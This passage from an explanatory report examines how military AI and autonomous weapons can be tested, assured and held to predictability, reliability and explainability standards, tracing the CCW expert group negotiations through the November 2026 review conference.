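One candidate is the Brier score, which statisticians use to grade weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The two hypothetical detectors described earlier each made 10 errors in 1,000 images, but all of detector A's fell among 50 foggy ones. A forecaster who knew this would give A a 20% chance of error in fog and none otherwise, and would score 0.0080. For B, the forecaster could only say 1% every time, and would score 0.0099.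 The scores are close because errors are rare and the score averages over all the images, but the difference between the detectors could determine whether a commander can use the weapon safely.

Under *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, developers argue for a claim instead of reporting a grade. The main claim is always that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks. Developers must support it with a structured argument and evidence, such as the source of the training data and the results of security tests. Officials then decide whether they have enough confidence in the claim, and developers must keep renewing the evidence after deployment.

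This would help with a problem that separate scores can hide. In one of the framework's examples, a security team tests a robot for familiar software weaknesses while a safety board approves its mechanical parts, and neither checks whether a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously. But the framework does not supply the common scale that Holland Michel asked for. It leaves the choice of risk-assessment method to the developer, so two programmes could support the same claim with evidence that nobody can compare. It offers a process, definitions and discussion, but defers templates and worked examples.

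### Testing and training

The fifth proposal calls for evidence that testing and training work, but most later work gives advice on how to do them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) published 22 model practices for testing military AI. It advises testers to match deployment conditions as closely as possible, choose methods that suit how interpretable the system is, and test continually. Marijan adds that a system should need new certification before anyone uses it in an environment where it wasn't tested. A reconnaissance system that has done well in Ukraine, for example, would have to qualify again for the desert. Militaries would also need to check vendors' self-certifications, because vendors can game them.

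Marijan recommends training operators in the principles behind a system's decisions and in the ways its display can nudge them towards a conclusion. Operators should also learn to question the system's output, which may be difficult in a hierarchical organisation. UNIDIR noted in 2025 that AI can create realistic, personalised training scenarios. These would give operators more practice, though a simulator may leave out the surprises they need to prepare for.

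Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that militaries should evaluate a model's "cognitive fit" within a team of people and machines, and how well that team adapts under uncertainty, as well as the model's reliability. This is consistent with Holland Michel's idea that understanding depends on the person as well as the system. A team might do better with a slightly less accurate model whose mistakes its members can catch. But Pfaff's article is a commentary combining military theory with cognitive science, and Marijan's recommendations also rest on argument rather than trials. To answer Holland Michel's question, researchers would have to train one group of operators, leave a comparable group untrained, and test which was better at anticipating a system's failures, including failures the training had not covered.

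### Failures that nobody can list

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), published eight months after *The Black Box, Unlocked*, examines those uncovered failures. An autonomous system works as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data on which engineers developed and tested it, and all four conditions are hard to meet in war.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* contrasts errors that tests reveal with errors that they miss. If tests show that a camera mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers know to watch for that error. If tests never reveal that an infrared sensor mistakes the heat of several radiators for people, soldiers have no reason to doubt the system until the shooting is over. Enemies can also cause such errors on purpose. Researchers once altered a 35 mph speed-limit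 sign with a piece of tape, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph.

More testing may hardly help when a system's failures have many rare causes. Suppose that any of 1,000 rare conditions would make a system fail, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of arising on any mission. The chance of failure per mission is then 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. In 100 test missions, engineers would come across roughly 10 of these conditions. If they fixed all 10, the chance of failure would fall only to about 9.4%. They would know quite well how often the system fails, but almost nothing about what will cause the next failure.

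This also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Spazian and colleagues, citing *Known Unknowns*, explain that if tests and reviews gave a military no specific reason to expect a certain data problem, its members were not required to guard against it, and nobody could reasonably blame them for the harm. Yet everyone knows that all autonomous systems fail, and that knowledge may itself be a reason to anticipate harm. Holland Michel asked Popular Science, "how do you enshrine that accountability" if a weapon has failure points that nobody could have found with existing tests?

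The paradox is less severe for the decision to use a weapon than for blame afterwards. A commander who knows that about one mission in ten will go wrong can account for that risk when estimating civilian harm, even without knowing the cause, and can be at fault for ignoring it. It would be much harder to convict the same commander over the particular radiators that the sensor misidentified as people. Holding a commander responsible for the decision to use the weapon still requires a trustworthy overall failure rate, which engineers can obtain only if their tests resemble the war in which the weapon will be used.

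Commanders can also limit the damage from failures they cannot foresee, for instance by allowing an autonomous weapon to attack only other machines. Holland Michel pointed out that such a rule still depends on data. If the weapon's information about a building is incomplete and it attacks people there, he said, "you're back to square one". A geographical boundary can also fail if an enemy feeds the weapon a false location. Limiting the weapon's fuel or ammunition is less precise, but it works even when all the weapon's data are wrong.

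## What the UN expert group did with the report's ideas

Governments in Geneva have agreed more easily on limits to where and for how long a weapon may operate than on how predictable it must be. By 2026, the expert group was debating whether autonomous weapons had to be "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", words close to Holland Michel's own. This is weak evidence that he influenced the group, because Wallach and the ICRC had made predictability an issue in Geneva before he wrote. UNIDIR itself made the clearest use of the study, presenting it to delegates twice and citing it in a paper for the group.

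### How UNIDIR brought the study to delegates

UNIDIR first presented the report on 23 September 2020, the day after publication. At the 45-minute online side event, Holland Michel spoke with Pascale Fung, who directed an AI research centre at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Side events run alongside the official meeting, so delegates could listen without committing their governments to anything.

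He spoke at another on 29 September 2021 with Aude Billard, a professor at the Swiss technical university EPFL. UNIDIR (2021) said many questions were still unanswered, including how to define predictability and understandability and how to build them into real weapons.

Earlier in 2021, Spazian and colleagues had matched the institute's research to the subjects on the group's agenda. Their paper has six headings and cites *The Black Box, Unlocked* under four of them:

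| Subject on the agenda | What they took from the study |
|---|---|
| Characteristics of the weapons | Predictability and understandability are hard to achieve, because of the nature of autonomous weapons and of war |
| The human element | Human involvement succeeds only if the system is understandable and predictable enough |
| Responsibility and accountability | After an attack, people must be able to work out why the system behaved as it did |
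| Legal reviews | Reviewers need a highly predictable and understandable system to judge precisely whether it will behave in the field as it did in tests |

The point about the human element probably mattered most to diplomats. Many governments that disagreed about a treaty accepted that people must exercise judgement over the use of force, and UNIDIR told them that this judgement depends on what people can foresee and understand. But Holland Michel co-wrote the paper with two others, so it shows what UNIDIR wanted delegates to take from the study, not what they actually took from it.

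According to Digital Watch, the 2020 group finished its work in April 2021 without agreeing on a substantive report, and the chair issued a summary instead. In the passages that Spazian and colleagues quote, the chair listed "reliability and predictability" among the characteristics worth examining, along with communications links and whether anyone could intervene after activation. The chair also recorded the view that operators must understand a weapon's characteristics in order to "exercise appropriate judgement" and stay within the law. These passages cover both predictability and understandability, the two subjects of Holland Michel's report, but don't indicate how much of either is enough. Governments had not agreed to the summary's wording.

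### The Red Cross proposal and the case for explicability

In May 2021, the ICRC recommended that governments prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also recommended banning those that target people and restricting the rest by type of target, duration, area, scale and situation of use. Its terms overlap with Holland Michel's, but it had been working on these ideas since at least its 2019 paper on predictability, so it did not necessarily take them from him.

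Holland Michel thought that limits on targets, duration, area and situation could keep autonomous weapons to the more predictable cases, but he warned that a rule based on a minimum level of predictability would be hard to apply. If a rule allows a drone to fly for 30 minutes within five kilometres of its launch point, an inspector can read both numbers from the drone's settings. To enforce the proposed ban, the inspector would have to decide whether trials on a desert range make the drone's effects in a crowded port "sufficiently" predictable, and governments have no agreed way of deciding that.

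Limits can also reduce how much a user has to predict. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC again asked governments to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. An autonomous weapon might strike the bus after it has returned to civilian use and is no longer a lawful target. A tank's status is much less likely to change between activation and attack.

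The campaign organisation Article 36, named after the treaty provision on legal reviews, put more weight on explanation. In *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability*, it argued that the law should require the inner workings of these weapons to be intelligible. Civilian rules on automated decisions already impose such duties, covering both the system itself and how organisations respond to people it has harmed. The organisation said a similar duty for weapons would rule out those that function in certain ways, give reviewers a basis for scrutinising weapons under development, and help courts and investigators judge how people used permitted weapons.

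A requirement of explicability differs from the ICRC's proposal, which concerned a weapon's *effects*. A landmine would easily pass a test of explicability despite its unforeseeable effects, while an opaque weapon might fail even if it were used on an empty stretch of sea, where its effects could be quite foreseeable. The requirement therefore does little by itself to protect civilians during an attack, and is mainly useful for review beforehand and inquiry afterwards. Lawyers would also have to decide what counts as an explanation. If a simplified model of the black box were enough, a developer could satisfy the rule with an account that is easy to read but partly wrong.

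### From the 2023 report to the rolling text

The group's 2023 report focused mainly on limits. According to Digital Watch's summary, it said that states should restrict the types of target and the duration and scope of operations, train operators adequately, and not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law. These measures are much closer to those Holland Michel thought workable than to a requirement for a minimum level of predictability.

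Later that year, the treaty's parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, began what delegates called a rolling text, a draft that he revised as talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists new versions of all or part of it from March, May and September 2025.

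Some of the wording became milder. The November 2024 version included a prohibition on weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch. By 18 December 2025, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS said only that such judgement and control "is needed" to ensure compliance with the law.

Under the December text, states may not use an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" to the extent that humanitarian law requires in the situation. This is close to what Holland Michel called predictability of effects, though the draft cites no research. Unlike the ICRC's 2021 proposal, it does not mention explanation, and it refers to existing law instead of using the word "sufficiently". How far effects must be anticipated and limited therefore depends on the circumstances, as Holland Michel had recommended,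 but the standard remains as vague as existing law.

Elsewhere, the draft tied foreseeability to things a commander can control. It said that those responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and adequately control its effects, including by limiting its targets, duration, area and number of engagements. It also said that the system should not be able to significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This last measure relates directly to Wallach's worry about weapons that change faster than anyone can retest them.

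The draft said that states should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, through testing, evaluation, guidance, training and "understandable human-machine interfaces". As in Holland Michel's account, understanding depends on the user as well as the machine. But the draft does not use the words "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" or "traceable".

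### Four words in September 2026

By July 2026, the chair's draft report included all four. According to the ICRC, it required that the functions that identify, select and engage targets be "adequately predictable and reliable", and it also called for traceability and explainability. The ICRC regarded these requirements and the prohibition on unforeseeable effects as parts of the same safeguard, one that puts the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. Over the next two months the wording changed repeatedly:

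| Word | December 2025 | July 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | absent | "adequately" | no qualifier | "adequately" |
| Predictable | absent | "adequately" | no qualifier | no qualifier |
| Explainable | absent | included | included | absent |
| Traceable | absent | included | included | included |

Delegates debated the requirements on 2 September. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the afternoon session, Spain called predictability, explainability and traceability "cornerstones" of compliance with the law. Mexico said they provided a basis for human control and accountability. Ukraine called the requirement for predictability and reliability "ordinary common sense" and wanted to keep it because any responsible user or commander would want both qualities.

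Other states accepted the ideas but worried about the standard. Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted the terms qualified by "adequately" or a similar word, as France had proposed. Australia explained that the terms have separate technical meanings. In its view, a system needed to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep the system's effects within the law.

The United Kingdom objected to the word "traceable". Engineers generally use it to mean that a system's data, life cycle and the logic behind its outputs can be reconstructed, not that an attack can be traced to the person responsible. The UK thought this so close to explainability that it suggested keeping only "explainable". The chair circulated a new draft the next morning that instead kept "traceable" and removed "explainable".

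The United Nations transcript of that afternoon, 3 September, shows that the delegations still disagreed widely. The United States wanted to delete the whole subparagraph, saying that it had fundamental concerns about the terminology and that the concepts needed much more work. It also wanted this and neighbouring paragraphs to state that their purpose was to promote compliance with humanitarian law. Israel supported deletion because it found the terms unclear, both in the precise standards they set and in how they related to the law. It was especially concerned about "traceable".

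Turkey pointed out that "adequately" now applied only to "reliable", though it did not ask for deletion. It said that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, and that unqualified wording could require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system. Holland Michel had made much the same technical point when he described some unpredictability as inherent in autonomy.

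Pakistan replied that it was not seeking absolute predictability either and would accept a qualifier. But it said that people can anticipate a system's behaviour and effects only if the system is predictable. It also could not see how anyone would ensure accountability without traceability. Switzerland asked how a state could assess collateral damage if it could not predict what its weapon would do. Ireland, Panama, Austria, Belgium and Peru also wanted to keep the remaining terms, and several delegations, including Chile's, regretted the loss of "explainable".

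No delegation defended absolute predictability, so Turkey and Pakistan's disagreement was narrow, and adding "adequately" might have resolved it. But states would again have had to decide what level is adequate. Israel's complaint was harder to answer because UNIDIR had described the same terms as ambiguous six years earlier. Holland Michel had proposed a common taxonomy then, but governments still had not adopted one, which gave opponents of the wording a respectable reason to remove it.

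Two universities proposed solutions. A speaker from Nottingham University suggested definitions for all four terms. Predictability would mean reliably anticipating a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use, while reliability would mean the probability that it functions correctly. These definitions separate the two properties but don't set how much of either a weapon needs. Adopting them would still have answered Israel's objection that the words had no settled meaning.

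The day before, according to the United Nations transcript, a speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security had suggested relying less on the labels because most of their substance was already elsewhere in the text. The prohibition on effects that nobody can anticipate covered predictability, the provisions on testing covered much of reliability, and the requirement that people understand a weapon's use and effects partly covered explainability. Only traceability was poorly covered, so the speaker proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, to let them review how a weapon had functioned.

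This was a sensible fallback, because a government can more easily reject an unfamiliar technical term than the idea that attackers must foresee the effects of an attack. But a military could meet the requirement to understand its weapons and still be unable to explain an attack to an inquiry. A log can show that a drone classified a bus as a missile launcher at a certain time, but it may not show why. Training can teach operators when a network tends to fail without enabling them to explain any particular decision.

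None of the delegations that spoke about these words on the two afternoons mentioned Holland Michel's study. They argued from humanitarian law, engineering usage and earlier drafts. If the study influenced them, it probably did so indirectly, by helping to make its questions familiar in Geneva.

The chair put the subparagraph aside for further work, and the group adopted its report by consensus the next day, 4 September. "Explainable" was therefore no longer in the draft the day before adoption, but the debate does not show whether the other three words survived the final changes. The prohibition on unforeseeable effects was also unsettled on the afternoon of the debate. Russia wanted to add language on other risks, while the United States said it would need significant edits.

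The adopted report also defines the weapons in a way that could complicate any requirement of predictability. It describes a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the parts involved may change from one attack to the next. It may then be unclear in advance which combination counts as the weapon, and testers cannot establish how predictable a system is until they know what belongs to it.

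Governments also disagreed about what the report was for. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but gave negotiators enough to start with. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the report's references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

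### The decision of November 2026

The expert group could only make recommendations to the parties to the CCW, who would decide at the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which began in Geneva on 16 November. Support for negotiations had grown from 42 countries in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 29 October, 163 countries in a committee of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to move to negotiations. Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, and nine countries abstained.

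Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, had drafted a mandate for the conference that provided for fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the draft in 2027. The United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

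The conference ended early on 21 November with much less than Schialer had proposed. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that the diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules. An all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing the Guardian. The great majority of states wanted a mandate leading to a binding treaty, but the parties settled for asking countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding.

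The new mandate still goes further than the previous one, which asked for only elements of an instrument. But it keeps the consensus rule, so the United States and Israel can again try to remove "predictable" and "traceable" from the text, and any government that wants to restore "explainable" will need their agreement.
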